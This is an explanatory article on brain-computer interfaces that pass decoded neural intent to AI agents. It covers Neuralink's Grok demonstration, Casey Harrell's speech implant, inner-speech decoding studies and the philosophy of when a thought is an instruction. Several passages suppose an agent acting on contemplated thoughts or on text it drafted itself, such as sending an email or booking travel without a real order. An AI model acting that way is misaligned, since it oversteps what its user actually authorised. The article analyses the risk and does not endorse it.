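# Decoded neural intent and stated commands: which signal an AI assistant should follow

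## How a brain signal reaches an AI assistant

A brain-computer interface (BCI) records brain activity and turns it into text, speech or control of a device. Most people with an implanted BCI are paralysed volunteers in clinical trials, who use it to move a cursor or produce words. Engineers have now also connected BCIs to AI agents, which are programs built around a large language model that carry out tasks on a computer with little supervision. A trained program called the decoder estimates what the user means to say or do, and the agent acts on this estimate, known as decoded intent. The user may also give a stated command at the same time, which is a deliberate instruction through a recognised channel such as voice, typing, eye gaze or an agreed signal. When the two conflict, the assistant has to decide what its principal, the person whose instructions it should follow, has told it to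 do.

On 29 October 2026 Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, published a video of a prototype that links its implant to an AI agent. A participant in VOICE, its trial for people who have lost their speech, silently said "Hey Neuralink" followed by a task, and an agent running Grok, a chatbot from another of Musk's companies, carried out the task on his computer. Antipov (2026), in *Grok начал получать команды от мозга. Neuralink показала экспериментальный интерфейс будущего*, explains that software recognises the brain activity that goes with the phrase, converts it into a command and passes the request to the agent, which can then operate the computer by itself. In the demonstration Grok took over the screen and opened YouTube, according to 凤凰网's *马斯克脑机接口最狠升级！Grok接入大脑，意念可操控AI了* (2026), a rather promotional Chinese account. Neuralink's engineers built most of the new features in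 a 72-hour session at the participant's home, and the company still treats the link to Grok as an experiment.

In the same session, the engineers also replaced the button that the participant had to press before and after speaking. A program now monitors the implant's signal, distinguishes rest from preparation to speak, and starts and stops the decoder accordingly. Each press was a burden for the participant, who has amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), the disease that destroys the nerve cells controlling the muscles. But the press was also a stated command that marked what followed as meant for the machine, and the program now makes that judgement for him. The risk is a false activation, in which the system starts an action although the user gave no instruction. Neither 凤凰网 nor Гоменюк (2026), in *В нейроинтерфейс Neuralink встроили чат-бот Grok*, gives a rate of false activations.

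The News International's *Elon Musk's Neuralink patient uses brain implant to say 'I Love You'* (2026) describes September 2026 footage of an earlier version, in which a participant deliberately started the system, thought a phrase and then confirmed it. Гоменюк and 凤凰网 mention no confirmation before Grok acts. A user hardly needs to confirm opening YouTube, but might need to confirm sending a message.

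### From electrodes to action

The first step is to record the signal with electrodes. Neuralink's N1 implant records the electrical activity of neurons in areas tied to movement and speech. A research implant from the University of California, Davis, has 256 electrodes in four small arrays in the left precentral gyrus, a strip of cortex that helps coordinate the muscles of speech. Both implants record patterns of neural firing, and software must infer words from them.

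Developers train the decoder on recordings made while the user tries to say known sentences, so that it learns which patterns of brain activity go with which sounds. Many times a second, it then infers the sound the user is trying to make, producing a set of probabilities, typically over phonemes, the basic sounds of a language. *An accurate and rapidly calibrating speech neuroprosthesis*, the first paper on the Davis implant, reports 99.6% accuracy with a 50-word vocabulary after only 30 minutes of training data. With a further 1.4 hours of data and a 125,000-word vocabulary, accuracy was 90.2%, and later training raised it to 97.5%.

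A language model, trained on large amounts of text, then turns the uncertain sounds into probable words. How much the model contributes depends on the quality of the recording. *Brain-to-Language Decoding*, a survey by Yang, Duan and colleagues (2026), points out that in systems that read brain activity from outside the skull, the text generator fills in information that the neural signal lacks.

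If an agent is attached, the text goes to a second language model, which interprets it as a request, works out the steps and performs them, such as opening a program, finding a contact, writing and clicking. Expectations therefore affect the result twice, once when the system predicts the words and again when the agent infers what the user means by them. If the decoder outputs "tell Anna I can't come", the agent still has to determine which Anna the user means and what event the user can't attend.

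The agent is attractive because decoding is slow and laborious for the user. According to 凤凰网, a task takes dozens or even hundreds of low-level moves with a brain-controlled cursor, and the user has to watch throughout. With an agent, the brain supplies one sentence and software does the rest. Each cursor movement also gave the user a chance to notice a mistake and stop, so the agent saves effort but removes most of those chances.

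An AI assistant can receive signals decoded from several kinds of brain activity. Decoding is best developed for attempted speech, in which the user tries to move the speech muscles, whether or not sound results. Another kind is inner speech, words spoken silently in the mind with no attempt to move. Press accounts of the Neuralink demonstration don't clearly distinguish the two. Antipov writes that the user says the wake phrase in his mind, but also that the system works on signals from the attempt to pronounce words, which is probably the more accurate description. Researchers can decode inner speech to some extent. Willett (2025), a developer of speech BCIs, said in slides for the German Ethics Council that using inner speech may allow faster and more comfortable communication. He added that developers must take care to preserve the user's agency, which he considers a solvable engineering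 problem.

Earlier systems decoded imagined or attempted movement. In *Cortical control of a tablet computer by people with paralysis*, three participants used signals from the motor cortex to operate an unmodified tablet. *Stable Decoding from a Speech BCI Enables Control* describes a participant with ALS who instead ran computer applications with six attempted speech commands. Median accuracy was 90.59% over three months without recalibration, so roughly one command in ten was decoded incorrectly, even with only six options.

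Other signals arise without the user doing anything to produce them. An error-related potential is a brain response, measurable at the scalp, that follows an error or an unexpected outcome. Other patterns of brain activity track mood or symptoms, such as the severity of depression or the stiffness of Parkinson's disease. Some implants already read these markers and adjust their stimulation of the brain in response. An assistant could treat an error-related potential as a hint that its last action was wrong, or a mood or symptom marker as a hint that its user is in an unusual state, but it would be odd to call either one an order.

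### How the decoder weighs evidence against expectation

The rule for combining the neural signal with the language model is Bayes' theorem. For each candidate wording the system calculates

P(words | signal) ∝ P(signal | words) × P(words)

The first factor on the right, the neural evidence, is how probable the recorded activity would be if the user were trying to say these words. The second is the probability the language model gives the words in this context, before the recording is taken into account. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The system scales the products so that they add up to one and outputs the wording with the largest product.

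Suppose that a user has finished a message and tries to say "don't send", and the system must choose between "don't send" and "do send". The recorded brain activity fits "don't send" three times as well as "do send". The language model, trained on text in which people who finish a message usually send it, gives odds of 10 to 1 for "do send". Combining the two gives odds of 10 to 3 for "do send", a probability of 10/13, or about 77%. The system therefore outputs "do send", the opposite of what the user tried to say.

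The system is working as designed in this example. If the language model's 10 to 1 odds accurately reflect what this user says at such moments, "do send" is the best guess and will be right about three times in four. But those odds come mostly from what other people usually write. Halting a routine action is by definition unusual, so the errors will tend to occur when the user is trying to stop something.

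Repetition helps, but slowly. If he says it again and the new evidence also favors "don't send" by 3 to 1, the combined evidence is 9 to 1. If the expectation still favors "do send" by 10 to 1, "do send" still wins with 53%. "Don't send" comes out ahead only at the third attempt, at 27 to 10.

The result also depends on a setting that the user never sees. Working decoders usually raise the language model's factor to a power w, which developers tune for the best average accuracy. In the example, "do send" gets 77% with w = 1. With w = 0.5, the language model's 10 to 1 ratio shrinks to about 3.2 to 1, and "do send" gets only 51%. Below roughly 0.48, the output flips to "don't send". This tuning minimises the total number of wrong words, so losing "don't" counts the same as losing "the".

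If the decoder passes on only the most likely text, the agent receives "do send" without the 23% chance that the user meant the opposite. A fairly easy fix would be to include the second most likely text and its probability. This wouldn't show how much of the text came from the brain signal, but researchers can test that by feeding a decoder noise instead of recordings.

### Two years of daily use

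The best evidence on how well decoding works in everyday life comes from Casey Harrell, a 47-year-old man with ALS who received the Davis implant in 2023. Card and colleagues published the results in *Nature Medicine* in June 2026. Harrell used the system at home for more than 3,800 hours over almost two years. He produced 183,060 sentences, nearly two million words, at an average of 56 words a minute, according to Nature Asia's press release, *Brain implant restores communication independence at home* (2026). He uses it to write emails and messages, browse the web and join video meetings. His carers now connect the system for him. In the team's previous study, he could use the speech system only when a researcher was there to set it up, according to UC Davis Health's *Brain-computer interface enables independent, accurate communication for man living with ALS* (2026).

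In controlled tests, where Harrell copied prompted sentences, the system got more than 99% of words right from a vocabulary of 125,000. In daily use, he rated 92% of sentences as at least mostly correct, but Yang and colleagues note that this figure includes sentences he had repaired. NIH's *Brain-computer device helps man speak* (2026) reports that he rated 79% correct or mostly correct and corrected a further 13% himself. Applied to all his sentences, these rates imply that about 38,000 did not come out acceptably at the first attempt and about 15,000 never did.

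Part of the gap between word accuracy and sentence accuracy arises because a sentence offers many chances for a wrong word. Harrell's sentences averaged about 11 words. If each word had a 99% chance of being right, independently of the others, around 90% of such sentences would be perfect. The observed 79% is lower, even though it includes sentences that were only "mostly correct". Free conversation is apparently harder to decode than prompted text, and Nature Asia lists consistently high accuracy in natural conversation among the remaining goals. It also notes that the study had one participant.

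Harrell sees the decoded words on a screen and can rate or correct them before the system voices them (Cassella, 2026, *Brain Implant Lets Man With Severe Paralysis Speak in His Own Voice*). An agent that acted on the first output would skip this step, so the accuracy of its input would be closer to 79% than to 92%.

Two million words at 56 words a minute come to about 600 hours of speaking. For most of the other 3,200 hours, the system was on while Harrell listened, read, moved the cursor or did something else. A program that automatically detects when the user is speaking has to avoid triggering throughout that time, so even a low hourly rate of false activations would add up to many.

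Neuralink reported on 28 October that one VOICE participant reached 75 words a minute in his first week, with 5.8% of words wrong and a vocabulary of 125,000. 凤凰网's *马斯克旗下脑机公司Neuralink新突破* (2026) notes that the company did not say what the test task was or how stable the result is. At that error rate, assuming independent errors, about one five-word command in four would contain a wrong word. Many of these errors would be harmless, but a wrong name or a missing "not" would change the meaning of the command.

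### Five ways the two signals can differ

For example, a man with ALS might have a speech implant and an eye tracker. His assistant has drafted an email accepting an offer on his house, and shows it with two buttons, "send" and "wait". The implant's decoder outputs "send it", but his gaze rests on "wait" long enough to select it. He cannot unsend the email, and the buyer may withdraw if no answer comes. At least five different situations could produce this pair of signals.

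One possibility is decoder error. He tried to say "don't send it", but the language model's prediction outweighed the neural evidence. He has only one wish, and his gaze conveys it correctly. Better electrodes, more training data or a lower weight on the language model would make this situation rarer. Gaze selection also produces errors, because people look at a button to read it as well as to select it, so the mistake could be in the gaze selection instead.

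Even a flawless decoder would output "send it" when the user did not mean the words as a command. He might be wondering whether to send it, or rehearsing what he would tell his wife. The detector that Neuralink built in October separates rest from preparation to speak, but it is not clear that it would also separate a remark to someone else in the room from a command to the assistant.

He may also have changed his mind. Perhaps he meant "send it", then noticed that the price in the draft was wrong and looked at "wait". Both signals were accurate when he produced them, and the later one would normally count. But the assistant has only their arrival times, and the order of arrival can differ from the order in which he formed the two intentions. The decoder takes time to collect a phrase and settle on the words, while a gaze selection takes as long as the eyes must rest on the button. The decoding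 delay is noticeable in practice. In a joint essay with the lead researcher (Harrell and Card, *Living life through a brain-computer interface*), Harrell lists a real-time brain-to-voice decoder that skips the text step among the three improvements he most wants.

The choice is harder when a momentary wish conflicts with a settled one. Suppose a man selling his house is tired of haggling and fully means "send it", while "wait" reflects his decision a week ago to send nothing about the house until his wife had read it. It could equally be that he has long been determined to sell and "wait" reflects a moment of nerves. In either case, both signals accurately reflect his wishes. Which wish deserves more weight depends on him as a person and can't be determined by measuring his cortex at that moment.

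Finally, a device may have altered his state of mind. Suppose he also has a stimulator for depression, and it has just raised its output. He feels bold, tries to say "send it", and would insist on it if anyone asked. The decoder has made no mistake and he has not wavered, but his boldness could be a return to his usual self or a side effect of the stimulation. The stimulation may also have influenced his eye movements as well as his attempted speech.

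A decoded intent and a stated command can conflict for different reasons, but the assistant receives the same two inputs in each case. As decoding improves, decoder errors will cause fewer of these conflicts, so the decoder will be right in a larger share of those that remain.

The user in this example also has a second channel that bypasses the implant, which not every user has. Harrell and Card report that the electrodes used to decode Harrell's speech can also move his cursor when he attempts hand movements. This surprised researchers, who had assumed that cursor control needed electrodes in another part of the brain. Harrell can also steer by eye gaze, and Cassella describes a combination in which he points with his eyes and clicks by thought. If "send it" and "wait" both come through one implant, a single fault, such as a shift in what the electrodes pick up, can corrupt both. Two channels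 that each fail 5% of the time will fail together in 0.25% of cases if they are independent, but may do so in up to 5% if they share a fault. A confirmation through the same implant is therefore less reliable than it may seem. If a user can no longer control his eyes, every command may have to pass through a decoder. A "stated" command can then only be one whose meaning he and the people who set up the system agreed on beforehand.

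## What makes a thought an instruction

The man selling his house can want the email sent, or have decided to accept the offer, without having told anyone to send it. Philosophers of action distinguish several states that people usually group together as "what he wants". An assistant that treats all of them as orders will sometimes act when he hasn't given an order.

An urge is a pull towards an action that comes without reflection, as when the draft appears after weeks of haggling and the man feels like getting it over with. A desire can last for years alongside opposing desires. He wants the money but also wants to stay where he is. Unlike urges and desires, intentions settle what he will do, according to Michael Bratman's *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987). Once the man intends to sell, he stops weighing whether to, starts working out how, and drops options that don't fit,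 such as rebuilding the kitchen. Bratman also stressed that plans are partial. An intention to sell this year leaves the price, the buyer and the day open, so an assistant that was certain of it would still not know whether to send this email tonight.

Elisabeth Pacherie, in *The phenomenology of action* (2008), divided intentions into three levels. A distal intention sets a goal in advance, a proximal intention starts the action in the present situation and guides it, and a motor intention specifies the movements. Mehta (2025), in *Brain-Computer Interface tool use and the Contemplation Conundrum*, uses two older terms from John Searle. A prior intention is formed before the action, while an intention-in-action exists only during the action, as when someone types a sentence without planning each word.

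In the house example, the man's distal intention is to sell, his proximal intention is to accept this offer now, and his motor intention is to shape his lips and tongue to say "send it". A speech decoder reads something close to the motor intention, so even a perfect decoder would not show whether he had decided to accept.

### A command needs an addressee

Even a firm intention to accept an offer now is a state of one person, whereas a command is an act that one person directs at another. J. L. Austin argued in *How to Do Things with Words* (1962) that people act by speaking, as when they promise, warn or give orders. An order also needs what he called uptake, which means that the hearer understands the words as an order. Searle later classed orders and requests as directives, which are attempts by a speaker to get a hearer to do something. Paul Grice's "Meaning" (1957) gives an account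 of how such attempts work. A speaker who means something intends to produce an effect in an audience, partly by getting the audience to recognise that intention. A woman who finds a valuation in a drawer and concludes that her husband wants to sell has learned this without his telling her.

Wanting something and ordering it can each occur without the other. A user may want an email sent but hold back because he promised his wife he would wait. Or he may reluctantly order it sent because he needs the money for his care. An assistant that detected his reluctance in the second case should not treat it as canceling the order.

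Words alone don't determine what a speaker is doing with them. Rainey (2022), in *Speaker Responsibility for Synthetic Speech Derived from Neural Activity*, separates speech production, the making of the words, from speech action, what the speaker does by saying them. Suppose someone with a speech implant is listening to a long conference talk and the device voices "When will this end?" The audience will probably hear an insult, but the user might be eager to ask a question, or just hungry. Similarly, a correctly decoded "send it" may or may not be an instruction.

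A user's choice of words can also mislead. Rainey (2023) points out in *A gap between reasons for skilled use of BCI speech devices* that skilled users will sometimes pick words because the device handles them well. A user who knows that his system confuses certain consonants may exaggerate a sound or substitute a word. Human listeners correct for much of this by assuming that a speaker's contribution fits the purpose of the conversation, which Grice called the cooperative principle. They hear "Lettuce no watch youth ink" as "Let us know what you think". An assistant needs similar tolerance. If the man has learned that "don't send" often comes out as "do send", he may say "hold" instead, and the assistant shouldn't conclude that he wants the email sent later.

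### The argument from closeness to the mind

One could still argue that the decoded signal deserves more authority than gaze or typing, because it comes from nearer the source. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. An instruction binds the assistant because it expresses the principal's will.
2. Decoded intent lies closer to the will than speech, typing or gaze, since the electrodes pick it up before any muscle moves.
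3. The closer a signal is to its source, the less distortion it carries.
4. When two signals conflict, the assistant should follow the less distorted one.

If all four hold, the assistant should send the email. Each of them is open to objection.

Expressing a wish doesn't bind anyone else to act on it unless the person decides to issue it as an instruction. A diary may express its writer's wishes more candidly than his letters do, but a secretary who acts on the diary has not been instructed to. The power to decide which wishes to issue as instructions includes the power to keep some of them private.

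The claim about closeness is mistaken because a signal can come from a user's brain without expressing the user's will. Electrodes in the speech motor cortex record activity close to the commands sent to the muscles, and a language model then fills in part of the sentence. The recorded activity may not even originate with the user. *The ethical significance of user-control in AI-driven speech-BCIs* (van Stuijvenberg et al., 2024), a review of the ethics literature, notes that the cortex from which these devices record is also active when a person hears speech. If the man's wife says "send it" and the decoder picks up his hearing of it, the signal from his brain expresses her wish.

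Some of the steps between an impulse and a public act are the person's own editing, so removing steps does not always reduce distortion as it does on a telephone line. In *Control and Ownership of Neuroprosthetic Speech*, Maslen and Rainey (2020) give the example of stopping one's arm just before it touches a hot stove. A device that detected the arm's movement early and completed it would carry out the impulse accurately but burn the person's hand.

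The last premise assumes that both signals reflect the same thing at the same time. If the man changed his mind between "send it" and "wait", both may be accurate, and comparing their accuracy won't show which one to follow.

Despite these objections, if tests show that the decoder gets a particular user's words right more often than his eye tracker does, the assistant has a reason to rely on the decoder. This will be true of some people. Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues list reasons why eye trackers fail many people with late-stage ALS, including unsteady head position, tired eyes and pupils dilated by medication. But the assistant would then be relying on the decoder because of its measured accuracy, and it would have the same reason to rely on an equally accurate keyboard.

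### Whether only a public act can instruct

The opposite view is that decoded intent can only be a clue to an instruction, never an instruction itself. On this view, a command needs uptake, so the person giving it must do something that the addressee can recognise as a command. Recognition in turn requires an act that other people can observe and check, such as speaking, pressing a button or looking at one. Brain activity does not qualify because it is hidden from everybody, including the person whose brain it is.

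This view protects private thought and gives users a simple rule about when the machine is listening. In the house example it also gives the cautious answer, "wait". But its starting point excludes some things an assistant may act on. Falling asleep is not a command, but the assistant is right to respond to it if the user said that morning, "if I fall asleep, turn off the light". The requirement that other people be able to check the act is also too strong, because an order written in a cipher that only the recipient can read is still an order. And an implant makes some brain activity observable by producing time-stamped text that the user can read on a screen. He doesn't need to inspect his motor cortex to do this, just as speakers don't need to inspect their vocal cords.

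The hardest case for the view that only bodily acts can instruct is a user with complete locked-in syndrome, who is aware but has lost all voluntary muscle control. *The Ethical Significance of Brain-Computer Interfaces as Enablers of Communication* explains that eye tracking and other aids that depend on remaining movement no longer work for such a person, while an implant can restore communication by decoding intended speech or movement. Under that view, this person cannot refuse a treatment or ask for the light to be turned off, even with a working implant. This seems a good reason to reject the view. A defender might answer that the text on the screen is the public act, but this user can produce and approve the text only through brain activity, so the defender would be conceding that brain activity can carry an instruction.

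A neural act can be addressed to someone. The Neuralink participant who summoned Grok also telephoned his wife, for the first time in seven years, during the same three-day session. 凤凰网 reports that the system fed his decoded speech directly into the phone's microphone channel. The phrase "Hey Neuralink" distinguished what he said to the agent from what he said to his wife. He produces the phrase on purpose, knows what it starts and can leave it out. It is doubtful that Grok recognises his intention in Grice's full sense, but here it only has to respond to an agreed phrase.

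The user might say the mark without meaning it as a command, for example when explaining to a visitor that he just says "Hey Neuralink" and then the name of a program. A system would also have to distinguish deliberate attempts to say the phrase from silent thought, which is more a question about brain recordings than about commands. Rainey cautions that imagined speech may not work as a control signal for people who receive their device after becoming locked in. Agreeing on the marks and practising them is therefore much safer while the person can still confirm by other means that he understands them.

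### Voluntary output and authentic output

Rainey, Maslen and colleagues (2019), in *Neuroprosthetic Speech*, distinguish voluntary output, which the user meant to produce, from authentic output, which truly represents him. A device might involuntarily reveal a user's private thoughts, producing output that is authentic but not voluntary. If he speaks on purpose and the device gets his meaning wrong, the output is voluntary but not authentic.

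In the house example, suppose the man thinks to himself that he would accept ten thousand less, and the assistant puts this in the email. The sentence does so much damage because it represents his view exactly. Now suppose he deliberately tells the assistant "ask for more time" and it receives "ask for more". He has given an instruction, but the assistant has received it incorrectly.

These two failures call for different responses. Output that is authentic but involuntary gives the assistant no instruction to carry out, however well it fits what the user believes. If the output is voluntary but garbled, the user has asked for something and is waiting for it, so the assistant should find out what it was rather than do nothing.

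A voluntary thought isn't necessarily an instruction, because a person can think something on purpose without wanting to say it. Rainey gives two versions of the conference story. In the "fleeting thought" case, "When will this end?" pops into the listener's head. In the "mere thought" case, the frustrated listener deliberately thinks it but means to keep it private. The device works as designed in both cases, and Rainey considers it unfair in either case to hold the listener responsible for the rude remark. A test based only on whether the user produced the thought deliberately would exclude the fleeting thought but accept the mere thought, so the assistant needs to know whether the user meant to express it.

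### Control over whether to act

Maslen and Rainey call this executory control, the user's control over whether and when something is said or done. They take the term from work by Steffen Steinert and colleagues, who observe that people have many desires and intentions on which they never act. To act, a person also needs something like an internal "go". In ordinary action, the "go" is always for a particular act, since people can't tell themselves to act without some act in mind. A BCI can separate the "go" from the particular act, because a user may switch the device on without having decided what to say, or form a complete sentence without having released it.

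Mehta argues that a movement can be voluntary but unintentional when the device misplaces the "go". Her example is based on Noland Arbaugh, the first person to receive Neuralink's implant, who uses it to play computer chess. She takes two conditions for intentional action from the philosopher Alfred Mele: the intention must accurately represent the movement, and the agent must guide its execution. A player without an implant can consider moving a pawn to d3, then to d4, and nothing happens until she moves her hand. A BCI player has to imagine a movement to make it, but she also imagines it when she is only considering the move.

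Mehta uses X for what the player intends to imagine and Y for what he intends to happen on the screen. She divides X into Xα, the moves he is contemplating, and Xβ, the move he has chosen. If the device acts on Xβ, the result is an intentional action. If it acts on Xα, she calls the result voluntary, because Y is fulfilled, but unintentional, because Xβ is not fulfilled. She calls this the "contemplation conundrum".

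Mehta's formula "Xα + Y" doesn't quite fit the case. She defines Y as the pawn's advance to d3, so Y is not fulfilled if the device plays d4. The formula fits only if the device plays d3 while he is still thinking about it, which gives him the right move too early. It is also debatable whether such a move is voluntary. He chose to imagine it, but Rainey's mere-thought case suggests that choosing to think something is different from choosing to do it.

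Arbaugh describes imagining the cursor moving and seeing it go where he wanted. In practice, thinking about d4 might at worst make the pointer drift, and he would still have to select the pawn and its square. Mistaking a thought for an instruction is more serious when an agent accepts a whole goal at once. If the man selling his house tries out "accept the offer" in his head and the agent takes it as an order, he has no later step at which to correct it.

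Mehta considers the suggestion that a higher threshold could separate chosen acts from contemplated ones, because a chosen act might produce a stronger signal. She replies that vividness of imagery varies greatly between people, that nobody has isolated a neural marker of intention, and that training users to control their signals well enough places a heavy burden on them. She proposes studying people with aphantasia, who cannot form mental images at will, to find out what a signal looks like without imagery. Her objections to thresholds are persuasive, but the problem of telling choice from contemplation mainly affects systems in which one signal both describes the act and triggers it. If the user has to give a separate, practised "go" signal, the device no longer has to recognise intention in general.

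Van Stuijvenberg and colleagues note that requiring a separate "go" signal may conflict with speed and with continuous speech. Maslen and Rainey therefore recommend a veto as well, which lets the user halt an output that has already begun. A veto works while the device is still speaking a sentence, but it is of little use for an email, which is sent instantly, so the user needs a chance to refuse before it is sent. Rainey's version of this is a "first listen", in which the user hears the proposed output before anyone else does.

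### Control over what is said

A user can decide that something should happen without deciding exactly what. Maslen and Rainey use the term guidance control for the user's control over the content and form of what is said or done, and they argue that it matters more for speech than for movement. One brain-controlled wheelchair accepts four commands (forward, stop, left and right) and avoids obstacles by itself. Its user probably doesn't mind which path the chair takes across the room, but speakers do care how their words come out. Speakers also often start a sentence with only what Maslen and Rainey call a "hazy intention", such as to agree or to object, and find the words as they go, so there may be no finished sentence in the speaker's head to compare the output with.

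An AI agent does both kinds of work. Opening YouTube is like crossing the room. Writing to the buyer is partly like that, because the man wants the offer accepted, but he may also care a lot about how the letter sounds, especially if he has known the buyer for years. An agent that treats writing the letter like opening YouTube will get the house sold but may embarrass him.

The remedies for this are less developed than start signals. According to van Stuijvenberg and colleagues, design mechanisms for guidance control remain largely conceptual. They also describe how a user with a hazy intention might accept a near miss with "Yes, I guess that's what I meant!", letting the prediction shape what he believes he thinks. But they also cite Sankaran and colleagues (2023), who argue that decoding without a language model is still so imperfect that adding one helps users say what they intend. That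 argument is fair for a decoder used to recover a sentence the user has attempted, but weaker for software that composes the sentence for him.

Bradford Smith's case is of the second kind. Smith, who has ALS and cannot speak, was the third person to receive Neuralink's implant. He announced on X that he was typing with his brain and invited questions. Futurism's *Nonverbal Elon Stan* reports that he used Grok to draft responses, and relays a concern from MIT Technology Review that this blurs the line between what Smith intends to say and what Grok suggests.

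If Smith read each draft and posted it himself, he had full executory control, because nothing appeared without his "go". He also had the drafting stage that Maslen and Rainey consider the great advantage of text messages over continuous synthetic speech. His guidance control is harder to assess. Where Grok supplied the wording, Smith had not attempted a sentence for the system to decode, so decoding accuracy doesn't apply, and the question is whether the words are his in some other way.

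Maslen and Rainey's account of ownership suggests that a user can own an output he did not compose. On their view, he owns it if, on reflection and knowing that the device influenced it, he would endorse it as fitting his lasting values and beliefs, or could give other reasons for standing by it. People say "you took the words out of my mouth" and mean it, and politicians deliver speeches that other people wrote. A drafting tool may also let someone who types slowly answer many people rather than a few.

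A click to accept a draft is weaker evidence of endorsement when the draft is hard to change. Someone who types quickly and leaves a draft unchanged has probably found it acceptable, because he could have changed it in seconds. A BCI user may need minutes of effort to make the same change, so he has a reason to let through wording he would otherwise have fixed. His approval is real, but he may not stand behind every phrase. Maslen and Rainey also suggest that a predicted phrase may count as the user's own because he has written and endorsed similar things before. This support is weaker if the same software drafted his earlier posts.

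An assistant should therefore treat approval of a text as an instruction to publish it, but not automatically as an instruction to do whatever the text mentions. Suppose the assistant drafted a reply telling a stranger that Smith would be glad to speak at a conference, and Smith posted it. He would bear some responsibility for saying so. Maslen and Rainey allow that a user can be responsible for producing an utterance without being to blame for its particular content. But if the assistant then booked the travel, it would be acting on a sentence it had written itself.

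## Separating silent thought from an order to act

A user needs a "go" signal mainly because some silent thoughts reach the decoder, as Kunz, Abramovich Krasa and colleagues (2025) found in *Inner speech in motor cortex and implications for speech neuroprostheses*. They recorded from electrodes in the motor cortex of four people. T12 (a woman of 68), T15 (Casey Harrell) and T17 (a man of 33) have ALS. T16, a woman of 52, had a brainstem stroke about 19 years before she joined the trial. T17 can move only his eyes. The other three can still make sounds, but strangers can't understand their speech.

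### One code for speaking and thinking

The researchers used seven short words, such as "kite" and "though". Participants tried to say each word, imagined saying or hearing it, read it silently, or listened to a recording of it. A simple classifier then guessed the word from half a second of brain activity. Random guessing would be right 14.3% of the time. For participant T12, the classifier was right 97.9% of the time when she tried to speak aloud and 72.6% when she only imagined the movements. For participant T16, it was more accurate on words she heard (92.1%) than on words she tried to say (80.0%).

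In most of the recordings, a given word produced a similar pattern of firing in all these conditions, but the pattern was weaker when the participant wasn't trying to speak. In T12, the differences between imagined words were about half as large as those between attempted ones. A decoder trained only on attempted speech recovered inner speech at better than chance in all three participants tested. Private thought would have been easy to screen out if the motor cortex kept speech activity that drives the muscles separate from speech activity that doesn't, as it seems to do when people reach with an arm.

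T12, Harrell and T16 also used inner speech to produce whole sentences from prompts in real time. With a 50-word vocabulary, their word error rates (wrong, missing and added words as a share of the words in the prompt) were 24%, 14% and 33% respectively. With 125,000 words, the rates ranged from 26% to 54% over three sessions with Harrell and T16, each scored on fewer than 30 sentences. By comparison, decoding of Harrell's attempted speech is more than 99% accurate in copying tests. All three still preferred inner speech, mainly because it takes less effort. In a quote on Willett's slides, Harrell compares attempted speech to being "stuck in quicksand" under a weighted blanket.

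### Thoughts that nobody had requested

Participants produced those sentences on request, and spontaneous thought might look different. To test this, Kunz and colleagues had T12 memorise a row of three arrows, such as up, right, up, and then move a joystick in that order. Nobody told her how to memorise it. While she waited to move, classifiers identified the arrow in each position at better than chance, probably because she was repeating the directions in her head.

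The classifiers might instead have detected her planning the hand movements, so the researchers ran two more tasks. One used a single arrow, which hardly needs a memory aid, and the other used a figure of three lines, which people are more likely to remember as a picture. In both tasks, the classifiers could no longer decode the directions from the speech area. When the researchers asked T12 to memorise arrows in words rather than as an image, decoding improved at all three positions. T16 showed a weaker effect, and only for the first arrow.

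In another task, Harrell and T16 counted shapes of one kind and color in a grid of 100, and the answer was between 10 and 20. The researchers decoded the recordings with an inner-speech decoder that could output only number words and had no preference for numbers in sequence. The decoded numbers rose as the count went on. But with the ordinary 125,000-word language model, the decoder produced an average of only 0.45 number words per trial for Harrell and 2.0 for T16, although each had presumably counted to at least ten.

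The last test came closest to ordinary thinking. The researchers prompted the two participants to recall something verbal, such as song lyrics, or to clear their minds. Verbal prompts yielded an average of 22 decoded words for Harrell and 9 for T16. The researchers could not decode complete, intelligible sentences from free thought. Most of the output was gibberish, and they withheld it, partly for privacy and partly because they couldn't tell whether it reflected what the participants had thought.

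So present implants are a long way from transcribing an inner monologue. For an assistant, the "clear your mind" result may be more worrying, because the decoder still produced about six words per trial for Harrell and five for T16. An agent attached to that decoder would have received text while its user was trying to think of nothing.

### The motor-intent dimension

Attempted and inner speech produce similar neural activity for the same word, so a decoder needs some other feature to tell them apart. Kunz and colleagues found one, which they call the motor-intent dimension. Their first experiment could not have shown it because it used separate blocks of trials for attempted and inner speech. Firing rates drift during a session, so researchers subtract each block's average, which in this design also removes any constant difference between the two kinds of speech. In a follow-up, the researchers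 therefore mixed both kinds of trial at random within the same blocks.

They described each trial by 128 numbers per electrode array, two for each of its 64 electrodes. Averaging all the attempted trials gave one point, c_attempted, and averaging all the inner-speech trials gave another, c_inner. The motor-intent dimension is the direction from the second point to the first, scaled to length one:

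v = (c_attempted − c_inner) / ‖c_attempted − c_inner‖

To test what this direction contributes, they removed it from each trial x:

x′ = x − (x · v) v

With the dimension intact, a classifier seldom confused attempted with imagined speech. After the dimension was removed, the classifier still recognised the words about as well, but it more often mistook an imagined "kite" for an attempted one. In all four participants, the gap between attempted and imagined speech was at least about as large as the gap between one word and another. This was true even of T17, in whom an observer would see no difference between attempting and imagining a word.

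Such a marker is more promising than a simple threshold on signal strength. In *Cortical activity increases in speech motor areas*, Cohen and Zhang (2026) scanned eight people who silently repeated syllables and found more activity in speech-motor areas during "loud" inner speech than during "soft" inner speech. Their analysis doesn't support conclusions beyond those eight people, but it suggests that an emphatic thought could cross a threshold set to exclude quiet ones.

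The motor-intent dimension can show that the user is trying to speak. This partly answers Mehta's objection that nobody has isolated a neural marker of intention, and it covers Rainey's conference listener, who never tries to say the rude remark. It therefore supports part of what Maslen and Rainey call executory control. But it can't show whom the words are for. If the man selling his house tries to say "send it" to his wife, he is trying to speak, just as he is when he says it to the assistant. Harrell uses attempted speech to talk to family, friends and colleagues, so an agent that relied on motor intent would have to treat every sentence as a possible order.

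The boundary between trying and imagining may also shift with habit. Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface*, report that Harrell gradually stopped using his voice when he tried to speak and only moved his face, which he found less tiring. His speed rose from about 30 to more than 50 words a minute. This still counts as attempted speech, but a user who kept reducing the effort might drift towards the pattern of imagined speech, which the decoder has learned to ignore.

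### Two safeguards

Kunz and colleagues based their first safeguard on the difference between attempted and inner speech. They trained a decoder on attempted sentences labelled with their sounds and on inner-speech sentences labelled as silence. The new decoder handled attempted speech about as well as before and produced little output during inner speech. They tested it only on recordings, so its performance in live use is not yet known. The recordings contained prompted sentences from a 50-word vocabulary, which are probably easier to recognise as inner speech than counting or mind-wandering. The method also excludes users who want to give commands by inner speech, because it trains the decoder to ignore inner speech.

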